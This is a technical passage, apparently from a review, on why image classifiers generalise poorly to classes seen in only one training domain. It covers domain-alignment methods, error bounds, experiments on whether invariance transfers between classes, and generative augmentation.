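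A developer can test whether the background reveals the domain by covering the object, such as an animal or the lungs, and training a small classifier to identify the domain from the rest of the picture. A rectangular mask is better than one that follows the object's outline, which would reveal its shape. If the classifier succeeds, the background contains information about the domain, and therefore about any class seen only in that domain.

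Success does not prove that the original model uses the background. Even after a failure, the model may rely on a shortcut inside the object, such as stain colour, which affects the tissue itself. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying the X-rays and still found signs of bias between databases.

Other tests target cues that a mask would miss. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detectors for specific cues such as sharpness and contrast. If such a detector can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found both cues in COVIDx, an open dataset from the computer science community, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The detectors find only the cues they are designed for, so those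 three datasets could still contain others, such as side markers.

To find out whether a model uses a cue, the developer has to change the cue and see whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers. Beery and colleagues cut the 44 deer out of their camera-trap training pictures and pasted them onto empty scenes, which helps to distinguish a network that has memorised the deer from one that has memorised them together with their background.

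### When to collect the missing pairs

If the class exists in the other domains and somebody can photograph or scan it there, collecting those images is usually the better solution. Even a few can help a lot. In the dog-and-horse calculation, adding eleven horse sketches would raise the probability of "horse" for a horse-shaped sketch to just over 50%, while extra horse photographs made no difference.

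The hospital benchmark in *WILDS* is a rough real-world comparison. Networks trained on tissue slides from three hospitals averaged 71.0% accuracy on slides from another hospital. When the researchers moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose to 82.9%. Every hospital in this benchmark has both classes, so the experiment did not fill in a missing class-domain pair, but it suggests that a small sample from the right domain can substantially improve accuracy.

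Collecting new images is almost unavoidable when a dataset has no shared classes. In Dataset II of the X-ray study, the repository and the disease explain the labels equally well. Adding a second repository with only positive images would make "COVID-positive" domain-shared by definition, but a model could still predict the label from the repository. The new images have to put both classes in the same domain. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases. Janizek added that better data had made a sizable difference to their models, while the choice of architecture had made little.

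Sometimes the images can't be collected because the species is rare or the hospital has no such patients. Simulation is one alternative. Beery and colleagues added 100,000 computer-generated deer to their training set and cut the error on deer at new locations by 39%, while the average error on other species rose by less than 0.5%. With 1.4 million simulated deer, the error on deer fell by 88%, but the error on other species rose by 13% because the network predicted "deer" too often.

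## Why methods that align domains do not help these classes

Most domain generalisation methods aim to make features similar across the source domains, on the assumption that a feature that stays the same from photographs to sketches will probably stay the same in cartoons. Some methods compare the same class across domains, which is impossible for a class seen in only one. Others compare whole domains, so a class that appears in only one domain becomes one of the differences that training tries to remove.

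### Methods that compare a class with itself

Class-conditional alignment trains a network to produce similar features for the same class in different domains. If the training set has photographs and sketches of dogs, the method adds the distance between their features to the loss. If it has horses only in photographs, this distance can't be computed for horses because there are no horse features from a second domain. The method therefore doesn't train the network to remove photographic detail from the horse features, although it does them no direct damage.

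*Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2019) names CCSA, CIDG and CIDDG as methods of this kind. CIDG and CIDDG also weight the training images so that each class has the same share in every domain, but no weighting can achieve this for a class when a domain has no images of that class.

Contrastive methods compare individual pictures, drawing the features of same-class pictures together and pushing those of different classes apart. If horses appear only in photographs, each horse is matched only with other photographs, so the loss can group horses by coat texture or lighting as easily as by shape.

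Meta-learning methods imitate a change of domain during training. MLDG, a widely used example, repeatedly divides the source domains into a meta-train part and a meta-test part. It takes a trial training step on the first part, measures the loss on the second, and favours updates that lower both losses. Kaai notes that such methods have difficulty when a class cannot appear in both parts. With horses only in photographs, there are two possibilities:

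- **Photographs in the meta-train part.** The trial step includes horses, but the meta-test sketches are all dogs. Recognising a horse in a new style earns nothing, while any probability given to "horse" on a sketch adds to the loss.
- **Photographs in the meta-test part.** The meta-test loss now includes horses, but the trial step contained none. At best, this favours updates on dogs that do not spoil the recognition of horse photographs.

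Neither split rewards the network for recognising a horse in a style other than photography, so MLDG lacks useful comparisons for this class. However, MLDG has no term that forces the features of whole domains to match, so it need not penalise the features that identify a horse. Akuzawa and colleagues also point out that it assumes nothing about how class and domain are related.

Much the same is true of methods such as Fishr and PGrad, which use training gradients instead of features. A classifier that labels every training picture correctly with high confidence has gradients near zero in every domain, so it can match them across domains without losing accuracy. But the sketch gradients come only from dogs, so they contain no information about what a sketched horse looks like.

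### Methods that compare whole domains

CORAL, a standard alignment method, penalises differences between domains in the covariances of their features, meaning how much the features vary and how they vary together. The earlier training set of 100 dog photographs, 100 horse photographs and 100 dog sketches shows how this affects a linked class. Suppose the network has found a shape feature that equals 1 for every horse and 0 for every dog, in any style. Its variance is 0.25 among the photographs and zero among the sketches, because they all show dogs. CORAL penalises this difference even though the feature does not depend on style.

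Adversarial methods such as DANN reach the same result differently. They train a second network, the discriminator, to predict the domain from the features, and train the feature extractor to make that prediction fail. In the example, only photographs have a shape feature of 1, so the discriminator can use it to identify them. Kaai and colleagues identify this problem for linked classes. The discriminator may infer the domain from the very features that the classifier needs, and training then pushes the extractor to remove them.

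A short identity separates the two things that such a penalty acts on. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive it for groups of people in research on algorithmic fairness, where the aim is often to remove group information from features. Write μ for the average feature of a set of pictures. For the dog-and-horse set, it becomes:

μ(sketches) − μ(photos) = [μ(dog sketches) − μ(dog photos)] − ½ [μ(horse photos) − μ(dog photos)]

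The first bracket is the effect of style on dogs, which alignment is supposed to remove. The second is the difference between horses and dogs, which the classifier needs. The factor of ½ is the share of horses among the photographs. A penalty on the left-hand side acts on both brackets. As the network removes more of the style effect, more of the penalty falls on the class difference, until with the perfect shape feature all of it does.

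Training could also make the bracketed terms cancel. The left-hand side is zero if the average dog sketch lies halfway between the average dog photograph and the average horse photograph. The domain averages then match because the network has made sketched dogs more like horses.

Adding class-conditional alignment rules out this solution but makes the problem worse for horses. If dog sketches match dog photographs and all sketches match all photographs, the second bracket must also be zero. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the general version for whole distributions: when two groups contain the classes in different proportions, features that match both overall and within each class carry no information about the class. Their theorem assumes that both classes occur in both groups, but the argument still works here because the empty pair drops out of the average.

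Some data augmentation methods have a related weakness. CrossGrad changes each training picture in the direction that most alters its predicted domain, while trying to preserve its class. Akuzawa and colleagues doubt that CrossGrad suits data where class and domain are related, because it assumes they are independent. Changing a horse picture so that it is less recognisable as a photograph may also make it more likely to be classified as a dog.

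### A proof with two domains

Perfect alignment always causes errors on the training domains, however large the network or the dataset. Suppose half of the photographs show horses and half show dogs, all the sketches show dogs, and the features have the same distribution in both domains. The classifier head receives only the features, so it labels the same share q of pictures "horse" in each domain.

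1. Every sketch labelled "horse" is an error, so the error rate on sketches is q.
2. Half of the photographs are horses, but the classifier labels only a share q of them "horse". It therefore misses horses amounting to at least ½ − q of the photographs.
3. The two error rates add up to at least q + (½ − q) = ½.

With a perfect shape feature, an unaligned classifier could have had no errors in either domain.

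The network can align the domains perfectly in two ways. It may give horses and dogs the same features, in which case no classifier head can tell them apart in any domain, including a new one. Or it may give half of the dog sketches the features of horses. It can then classify every photograph correctly but gets half of the sketches wrong, and "horse" is likely to have low precision in a sketch-like target domain. In practice the classification loss penalises both outcomes, so training reaches a compromise that depends on the weight of the alignment term.

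*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general rule for two classes. If a classifier predicts a class at the same rate in two groups, its error rates in those groups add up to at least the difference between the class's true frequencies in them. Here the difference is ½, so at least one domain has an error rate of 25% or more. The paper also shows that no larger bound holds in general.

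Their proof also covers partial alignment. If the share of images the classifier labels "horse" is 30 percentage points higher for photographs than for sketches, the minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The conflict therefore weakens as the alignment weakens, and it disappears only when the classifier is free to match the real difference in how often horses occur in the two domains.

In the second X-ray dataset of DeGrave and colleagues, one repository had only COVID-positive images and the other only negative ones, so their shares of positive images differ by 100 percentage points. If the two repositories were perfectly aligned, a classifier's error rates on them would add up to at least 100%, which is no better than giving every X-ray the same label.

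The same reasoning works for more than two classes if the difference is measured as the total variation distance between the class proportions (half the sum of the absolute differences). For the training set with people, dogs and horses in photographs and people, guitars and giraffes in cartoons, the distance is 2/3 if there are equal numbers of each. With aligned features, the error rates on the two domains would therefore add up to at least 67%. Only part of this is due to the linked classes, horse and giraffe. The rest is due to dogs and guitars, which are shared classes but are each missing from one of these two domains.

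The minimum sum of the error rates can be tiny when there are many classes. If one class out of 65 is missing from a domain and all the others are balanced, the minimum is only about 1.5%. Never recognising the missing class would by itself produce this much error.

### The lower bound for domain adaptation

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related result that measures the alignment of the features themselves:

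ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ (d(Y₁, Y₂) − d(Z₁, Z₂))²

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates in two domains, and d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The first distance is between the two domains' class proportions, and the second is between their features. The bound applies when the first is at least as large as the second. The paper is about one source and one target domain, but the inequality holds for any two domains that share a network.

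For the dog-and-horse example with perfectly matched features, the formula gives a minimum of about 0.16, while the direct proof gives 0.5. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. Its advantage is that it also applies to partly matched features, whatever classifier follows them.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) puts the result more strongly, stating that better alignment means a worse joint error whenever the class proportions differ. Strictly speaking, better alignment raises only the minimum joint error. A poorly trained network's error may be far above that minimum, so some alignment can still reduce it.

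Zhao and colleagues observed this kind of pattern when they used DANN to adapt digit classifiers between MNIST, USPS and SVHN. In all four tests, accuracy on the target rose within ten iterations, then declined slowly while accuracy on the source kept improving. The three datasets contain the digits in different proportions, as the theory requires, but every digit occurs in all of them. The decline is consistent with the bound, though other effects of long adversarial training could have contributed.

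Alignment can fail even when both domains have the same class proportions. Zhao and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional example with two classes, each making up half of both domains. A single classifier labels all of the original data correctly. A simple shift makes the domains coincide exactly, but it places each class in one domain on top of the opposite class in the other. After the shift, any classifier is wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so its error rates in the two domains add up to 1.

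Linked classes make this kind of mismatch easy. Suppose the photographs are half dogs and half horses, and the sketches are half dogs and half cows. A model could align the domains perfectly by giving horse photographs and cow sketches the same features, but the classifier could then no longer tell horses from cows. An alignment penalty that ignores class labels would not prevent this.

### How much domain information training can safely remove

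The proofs show that fully aligning the domains removes information needed to identify the class. Akuzawa and colleagues derived a limit on how much domains can be aligned without reducing accuracy. They measure invariance by the conditional entropy H(d|h), the uncertainty about the domain d that remains when the features h are known. Adversarial training pushes H(d|h) towards H(d), where the features contain no information about the domain. But if each picture determines its class with certainty, features that preserve the class can raise H(d|h) only to H(d|y), the uncertainty about the domain when the class y is known.

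In the dog-and-horse set, two thirds of the pictures are photographs, so H(d) is 0.918 bits. All the horse pictures are photographs and the dog pictures are split evenly between the two domains, so H(d|y) is 0.667 bits. The difference, 0.251 bits, is the mutual information between domain and class. Any features that separate horses from dogs must contain at least this much information about the domain. The mutual information is zero only if every class has the same share in every domain.

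When labels are uncertain, their theorem guarantees a conflict only if the mutual information exceeds the uncertainty about the class given the picture, but a conflict can also occur when it does not. In the earlier version of the example, where 10% of dogs have a horse-like outline and 10% of horses do not, the uncertainty is 0.313 bits and the theorem does not guarantee a conflict. Yet the best classifier has error rates of 0.1 on photographs and 0 on sketches, and full alignment would raise their sum to at least 0.5.

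The AFLAC method aims for the lower limit instead of full invariance. It trains the extractor so that the discriminator's predictions match how often the class occurs in each domain. The target is 50% photograph and 50% sketch for a dog, and 100% photograph for a horse. This removes the pressure to make horse features resemble dog features, but it creates no pressure to remove photographic style from horses, because features that reveal a photograph help the discriminator reach the 100% target. AFLAC can stop alignment from harming a linked class, but nothing in its formula would make the class generalise.

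The experiments compared AFLAC with an ordinary network, adversarial alignment, and a version of AFLAC designed for full invariance. Besides PACS, they used WISDM, which has movement data for six activities by 36 people, and IEMOCAP, which has recordings of emotional speech by ten actors. Each person or actor is a domain.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Adversarial alignment | AFLAC, full invariance | AFLAC |
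|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 67.4% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| WISDM | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| IEMOCAP | 62.4% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

AFLAC has the best average in each row, but its margins on PACS and WISDM are about the size of the standard errors for single tests. Adversarial alignment has a larger deficit on IEMOCAP because of one actor, for whom it scored 47.2% and the ordinary network scored 76.6%. For the other nine actors, its average was about one point higher than the ordinary network's. The theory does not explain the drop, because class and domain were not especially closely related in that actor's test.

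A test on handwritten digits, with each rotation angle as a domain, gives clearer evidence because the researchers controlled the relation between class and domain. Digits 5 to 9 had 100 images at every angle, while digits 0 to 4 had between 25 and 100. In the two versions with the largest imbalances, replacing full invariance with AFLAC's limit improved the F-measure by 3.6% and 4.5% for digits 0 to 4, and changed it by 1.9% and −0.2% for digits 5 to 9. In a version with milder imbalances, digits 0 to 4 gained 1.2% and digits 5 to 9 gained 1.6%. Every digit had images at every angle in all versions, so these results concern uneven classes, not linked ones.

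In some tests, full alignment at a well-chosen strength beat AFLAC on the target domain. Akuzawa and colleagues suggest that it can sometimes be worth losing accuracy on the source domains to do better on a new one. But the strength is hard to choose, because validation on source data did not reliably select good values, and it is even less informative for a linked class. In the FOND experiments, neither CORAL nor MLDG was clearly better than ERM on linked classes.

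### Kaai's argument from error bounds

Kaai gives a theoretical account of why linked classes do worse than shared ones. It starts from a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, which limits the error of a classifier h on a target domain T when the labelled data come from a source S. With probability at least 1 − δ:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D(S, T) + 4 √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

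- ε_S(h) is the error on the source.
- D(S, T) is a divergence estimated from unlabelled pictures. It is large if some pair of available classifiers disagrees much more often in one domain than in the other.
- The square root shrinks as the number m of unlabelled pictures from each domain grows. It increases with v, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available classifiers are.
- λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on both domains. Ben-David and colleagues warn that if λ is large, training on the source alone offers no hope of a good target classifier.

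Kaai takes the version of the error bound for several source domains, sets λ to zero and compares the remaining terms for linked and shared classes. A linked class has examples from only one source domain, so its sample-size term is larger than a shared class's. Its divergence term is the distance between the features of that domain and those of the target. For a shared class, the divergence term is a weighted average of these distances over several sources.

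Nobody can measure the distance to the target during training, so alignment methods minimise the distances between sources instead. For a shared class, this favours feature extractors that bring the sources together. When a class appears in only one source, the only distance to minimise is from that source to itself. This is zero for every extractor, so minimising it does not favour one over another. Kaai concludes that the features of a linked class should end up further from the target than those of a shared class.

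The point that the surrogate is empty is sound, and it describes the same failure that class-conditional alignment has. The conclusion about which classes do worse is less secure, because a class can have a higher upper bound on its error than another class and still have a lower error. The bounds are also far too loose to be informative for modern networks. With a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for networks of this size, and 10,000 pictures per domain, the square-root term alone is about 180, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

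The thesis also describes the sample-size term as shrinking in proportion to 1/m, but because of the square root it shrinks roughly as 1/√m. A class with a third of the examples therefore still has a larger term, but by a factor of about 1.7 rather than three.

Setting λ to zero has more serious consequences, because it removes the term in which the damage from alignment would appear. Kaai justifies the assumption by the enormous capacity of neural networks, and a large network may well be able to classify the original pictures correctly in both domains. But once alignment has changed the features, the relevant λ is the lowest error a classifier can reach using those features. In the one-dimensional example of Zhao and colleagues, alignment raises λ from 0 to 1. In the dog-and-horse proof, λ is at least ½ between photographs and sketches.

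*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes the trade-off between divergence and joint error in general terms. The divergence is a maximum over the classifiers that can be built on the features, and the joint error is a minimum over them. Discarding information leaves fewer possible classifiers, so the divergence can only fall or stay the same, and the joint error can only rise or stay the same. An extractor that turned every picture into the same list of numbers would reduce the divergence to zero, but its features would be useless for classification.

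Kaai argues for the final inequality, that a linked class has a larger divergence from the target than a shared class, but does not prove it. The inequality can fail if the target resembles the linked class's only domain. Suppose horses occur only in photographs, dogs occur equally in photographs and sketches, and the target is a new collection of photographs. If the target's distance is 0.1 from photographs and 0.9 from sketches, the divergence is 0.1 for horses and averages 0.5 for dogs. Alignment might reduce the average for dogs, but not necessarily below 0.1. The lower accuracies of linked classes in Kaai's experiments are consistent with the inequality but do not test it, because the experiments measured accuracy rather than divergence.

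The comparison also treats linked and shared classes as separate tasks, each with its own feature extractor. A separate task for horses would contain no dog sketches, so the network could not learn that sketches are never horses. The argument therefore covers low variety and small samples but not the domain shortcut. An actual classifier uses one extractor for all classes, so aligning dog photographs with dog sketches also changes the features of every horse, even though the loss contains no comparison between horses. The bounds do not determine whether this change makes horses easier to recognise in a new style.

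## Whether invariance learned on some classes carries over to others

A network trained on photographs and sketches of dogs must learn to recognise them without relying on colour, fur or shading. If it learned to recognise animals in general this way, it could also recognise a sketched horse, even if every horse in training was a photograph. FOND relies on this transfer from classes seen in several training domains to classes seen in only one. Experiments on related tasks have found such transfer under some conditions and very little under others.

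### What transfer requires

The nuisance, meaning the change that the classifier should ignore, has to act on every class in the same way. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, call such nuisances class-agnostic and give lighting as an example. (Allan Zhou, the first author, is not the Zhou of the domain generalisation survey.)

The network must also have learned to ignore the nuisance in general. Suppose it has one feature for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in sketches, and both raise the score for "dog". The network is then invariant for dogs, but neither feature helps it recognise a sketched horse.

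In symbols, T(·|x) is the distribution of altered versions x′ of a picture x. A classifier is invariant if its class probabilities stay the same:

P̂(·|x) = P̂(·|x′) for x′ drawn from T(·|x)

The transfer assumption is that if training makes features invariant to domain for pictures of the shared classes, it also does so for pictures of classes seen in only one domain.

The assumption that invariance carries over between classes is plausible for lighting, which changes a picture of a dog in much the same way as a picture of a horse. It is less plausible for blur in X-rays, which would hide a hairline fracture sooner than an enlarged heart. It is false for some changes, such as mirroring, because a mirrored dog is still a dog but a mirrored letter may be wrong or mean something else. This is probably why Zhou and colleagues found that randomly flipping the training images made their classifiers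 worse on handwritten characters and traffic signs.

An invariance learned on some classes can also remove information needed to recognise others. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, pasted small pictures of ten objects at random onto the photographs of CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. They trained a network to classify the photographs, froze its features and trained a new final layer to identify the pasted objects. This layer was right 15% of the time, where chance is 10%. A network trained on the photographs without the objects reached 56%. The first network had learned to ignore the objects because they were irrelevant to its task.

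Colour could be lost in the same way if it is irrelevant to every shared class but distinguishes a linked class from the class it most resembles. The risk should be smaller here, because the linked class is in the training set and the classification loss favours features that identify it.

### Characters with thousands of examples or only five

To measure transfer, Zhou and colleagues used Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They made three versions of it, each with a different nuisance:

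- **Rotation:** each character turned by a random angle.
- **Background:** the black background replaced by a random shade, up to about 40% of full brightness.
- **Stroke:** the lines thickened in 60% of the images and thinned in the rest.

They changed each image once, before training, so a class with five images had only five rotations. Ordinary data augmentation would have produced new versions of each image throughout training.

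The researchers then removed images so that a few classes were large and most were small. For each nuisance they built 30 training sets, each with a different random ranking of the classes by size. Every set had 7,864 images, of which 4,828 belonged to the largest class. Class size fell with the square of the rank, so the second-largest class had about 1,200 images and around 20 classes had the minimum of five.

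Their measure of invariance is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, or eKLD, between the class probabilities before and after a change:

eKLD = E [ Σⱼ P̂(j|x) log ( P̂(j|x) / P̂(j|x′) ) ]

The sum runs over the classes j, and E is the average over pictures x and their altered versions x′. An eKLD of zero means the change has no effect on the predictions, and a higher value means less invariance. The fall from 90% to 8% in the dog-and-horse calculation would give a divergence of nearly 2. eKLD measures consistency, not accuracy, so a classifier that gave the same answer to every picture would also score zero.

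Zhou and colleagues computed the eKLD for each class on unseen test images. It rose as the classes got smaller, for all three nuisances, so invariance did not transfer fully. If it had, a class with five training images would have scored about as well as one with thousands. The main experiments used ResNet-20, a small version of a standard image network, and a simpler convolutional network gave the same pattern.

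In the later part of training, the researchers resampled the data so that the network saw images from every class equally often. This lowered the eKLD for classes of a given size, but small classes still had a higher eKLD than large ones. Resampling repeats the same five rotated characters more often but adds no new rotations.

Small classes had both fewer original characters and fewer random variations of them. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues built further datasets in which every class started with five original characters, and enlarged some classes by adding more variations of those five. The network was again more invariant on the larger classes, so the trend depends largely on how many variations it sees rather than how many originals. The control does not rule out an effect of class size itself, because each extra variation was also an extra training image.

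Domain-linked classes differ from these small classes in three ways, and the first two make transfer harder:

1. Even the smallest class of characters had five random rotations. A class that occurs only in photographs has no examples at all of the change to another style.
2. The rotation of a character gave no information about its class, whereas the style of a picture does when classes are linked.
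3. A linked class need not be small, so it may be well learned in its own domain, unlike a character with five examples.

The results therefore can't be used to predict how large the failure will be for a linked class. But they show that a network trained on thousands of examples of a nuisance in one class can still be sensitive to it in another.

### One digit with one missing rotation

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested a case closer to a missing class–domain pair. They rotated every handwritten digit in MNIST to a fixed number of evenly spaced angles. In training, nine digits appeared at every angle, and the remaining digit appeared at every angle except upright. They then tested whether the network could recognise that digit upright. They repeated this with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class.

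With eight angles, a plain fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new images of the combinations they had trained on, but were considerably less accurate on the missing combination. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Accuracy improved with more angles, and with enough of them the networks recognised the missing combination. A digit turned by a few degrees looks much like an upright one, so the networks may have succeeded without learning a general rule about rotation.

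Perin and Deny explain the results with a theory of infinitely wide networks. In this limit, training amounts to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a picture from its similarities to the training pictures. The architecture fixes how the network measures similarity. For two classes with labels +1 and −1 and a suitably regular arrangement of pictures, the error on one missing picture is

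ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all the pictures, including the missing one. λ_N belongs to the pattern that alternates between the two classes, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the eigenvalues. The classifier chooses the correct class if ε is below 1.

In a small invented example, there are two digits, each shown upright and upside down, and one of the four pictures is missing from training. Let a be the similarity between the two poses of one digit, b the similarity between pictures of different digits, and 1 the similarity of each picture to itself. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are then 1 + a + 2b, 1 + a − 2b, and 1 − a twice, and the second is λ_N.

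| Similarity between poses of a digit (a) | Similarity between digits (b) | Error ε | Result on the missing picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | wrong |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 | correct |

In both rows, the training set includes the other digit in both poses. Those two pictures affect the prediction only through their similarities to the other pictures, and the kernel cannot apply the change between them to the incomplete digit. According to the theory, the network succeeds when the classes are far apart and the training poses are close together.

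This is a problem for linked classes. A sketch of a horse may well look more like a sketch of a dog than like a photograph of a horse, and the training data has no horses in the intermediate styles that might connect the sketch to the photograph.

The theory has important limits. Real digits do not have the regular arrangement that the formula requires, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to impose it. The formula then tracked the error well for pairs of single digits, but with 13 examples per class it no longer predicted the size of the error correctly. The theory also assumes that the similarity measure stays fixed during training, whereas real networks change their features as they learn. Perin and Deny acknowledge that networks whose features change might learn such symmetries, at least in some cases.

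Architecture also affects whether invariance carries over. A convolutional network that averages its features over the whole image made no errors on digits in positions missing from training, because its design ignores position. Its error rate was also very low on missing rotations, although the design does not guarantee that it ignores rotation, and the researchers cannot fully explain this result. No known design similarly guarantees that a network will ignore the difference between a photograph and a sketch.

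### Experiments in which invariance did carry over

Other experiments have had more success with unfamiliar views of objects. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) used datasets containing every combination of object and viewpoint, which let them control which combinations a network saw. One dataset had five car models in computer-generated street scenes, each shown from five ranges of angles. Another had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions.

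Madan and colleagues set aside one combination from each row and column of the grid for testing, then trained networks on different numbers of the rest. They kept the total number of training images the same, so a network trained on more combinations had fewer images of each. As the number of training combinations grew, accuracy on the unseen combinations rose substantially, while accuracy on familiar ones fell somewhat. They checked separately whether the rise was due to unseen viewpoints having closer neighbours in the larger training sets, and found that it was not.

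The networks had to identify both the object and the viewpoint, and the main results combine the two accuracies, so they do not measure object recognition alone. Every object also had the same number of training viewpoints. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of training on more viewpoints for every class, but not whether classes seen from many viewpoints help a class seen from only one.

Using a separate network for each task worked much better on unseen combinations than sharing most layers between the tasks. Doubling the width of the shared network did not close the gap. Madan and colleagues attribute the advantage to individual neurons that respond strongly to one object from every viewpoint. They scored each such neuron by

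√(S × I), where S = (â − ā) / (â + ā) and I = 1 − (max − min)

Here â is the neuron's average activity for its preferred object and ā is its average for the others. The maximum and minimum are over viewpoints of the preferred object, with activity scaled from 0 to 1. A neuron with averages of 0.8 and 0.2, whose activity varies between 0.7 and 0.9 across viewpoints, scores 0.69. These scores rose along with accuracy on unseen combinations, but this correlation does not prove that the neurons caused the improvement.

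The training set in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) more closely resembles a mixture of shared and linked classes. It shows some aeroplanes at all orientations and others at only a few, such as nose down. The test images show the second group at orientations missing from training. The results suggest that invariance learned from the aeroplanes seen at all orientations carries over to the others. But aeroplanes have similar shapes, so transfer between them may be easier than between a horse and a guitar.

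Speicher and colleagues tested transfer to objects not in the training set. They pasted cut-out photographs of objects onto nature scenes and applied one of 18 kinds of change, such as rotation, blur or a shift in hue. Each class had a single cut-out, so the variation within a class came only from the change and the background. For each kind of change, they trained a network on 30 objects and measured how sensitive its features were to that change in other pictures.

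Sensitivity is the average distance between the features of two pictures that differ only in the change, divided by the average distance between two random pictures from the dataset. Zero means complete invariance. The results for ResNet-18 were:

| Test pictures | Trained on the same change | Trained on another change | Trained without changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
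| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The invariance carried over almost completely to new objects, but much less to ordinary photographs or random patterns. Other architectures lost a little more invariance on new objects. For VGG-11, an older convolutional network, sensitivity rose from 0.12 to 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was also small compared with the standard deviation between results, which was about 0.2.

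This result is much better than that of Zhou and colleagues, perhaps because of the training data. Each of the 30 training objects appeared in well over a thousand images covering the full range of changes, so no object was associated with a particular version of the change. The network could not learn such an association for the new objects either, because it never saw them in training. It can learn one for a linked class, which is therefore worse off in this respect than a new class.

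Another difference between the two studies is that Speicher and colleagues measured features, while eKLD measures the final predictions. Features that change little on average can still contain enough domain information for the classifier head to use.

In a further experiment, Speicher and colleagues trained networks on between one and eight kinds of change and tested them on tasks with more or fewer. Accuracy stayed close to 100% when the networks had learned extra invariances, but fell quickly when they lacked ones the task required. For linked classes, this suggests that the shared classes need to cover every important way in which the target domain differs from the linked class's training domain. For example, training on dogs in photographs and paintings would be of limited help if the target pictures were also blurred. These tests used artificial changes, whereas a 2025 study of CLIP,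 a model trained on images with captions, examined transfer between image styles.

### Generating the missing variation

If a classifier does not transfer invariance by itself, a second network can learn the nuisance and apply it to the classes that lack it. Zhou and colleagues call their version generative invariance transfer, or GIT. It has two stages:

1. **Learn the changes.** GIT uses MUNIT, a network that translates pictures from one dataset into the style of another. MUNIT separates a picture's content from its style, so it can redraw the same content in several styles. Zhou and colleagues gave it the same dataset on both sides, so that it learned the variation within that dataset. It does not receive the class labels, which encourages it to apply the same changes to every class.
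2. **Train the classifier.** GIT selects part of each training batch, typically half, and replaces the pictures from small classes with altered versions. The labels stay the same. Large classes keep their original pictures, because they already contain enough variation and the generated images are of lower quality.

On the character datasets, GIT made invariance more even across classes and improved it most in the smallest ones. Applying GIT to all classes sometimes reduced invariance in the largest ones.

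The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over classes, with resampling in every column. LDAM is a loss function designed for unequal class sizes. All the datasets have a few large classes and many small ones.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy + GIT | LDAM | LDAM + GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, background | 42.2 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 58.9 |
| Characters, stroke | 39.5 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 56.8 |
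| German traffic signs | 64.5 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0 | 42.7 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0 | 17.4 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| iNaturalist | 57.6 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |

Part of the 10.7-point gain on traffic signs only recovers accuracy that resampling had lost. Compared with ordinary training, which scored 68.9%, the gain is 6.3 points. This gain also depends on restricting GIT to small classes. With cross-entropy and GIT applied to every class, accuracy was only 66.2%.

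On iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species, GIT lowered accuracy with every loss tested, though each figure comes from a single training run. Zhou and colleagues suggest that so many classes may need a more powerful generator that can alter a picture without losing the details that identify the species. The table omits rotation because they did not try to teach it to MUNIT. They knew of no work in which a model of this kind had learned to rotate images.

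Simpler augmentation can do as well as GIT. With cross-entropy, RandAugment, which applies random combinations of hand-written image changes, beat GIT on CIFAR-10 (78.8% against 77.3%) and CIFAR-100 (45.5% against 42.7%). With LDAM, GIT was about one point better on both. A learned generator is more useful when the change is hard to program, such as a different background or a different hospital's scanner.

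For a linked class, the generator would have to produce every example of a missing class-domain pair, such as horse sketches from horse photographs. Convincing sketches would address the cause of the penalty on sketched horses in the dog-and-horse calculation. But training the generator on all the photographs and all the sketches could recreate the problem with aligning whole domains. MUNIT's training rewards pictures that look like real examples of the target style. If every real sketch shows a dog, making the generated horses look more like dogs can increase the generator's reward.

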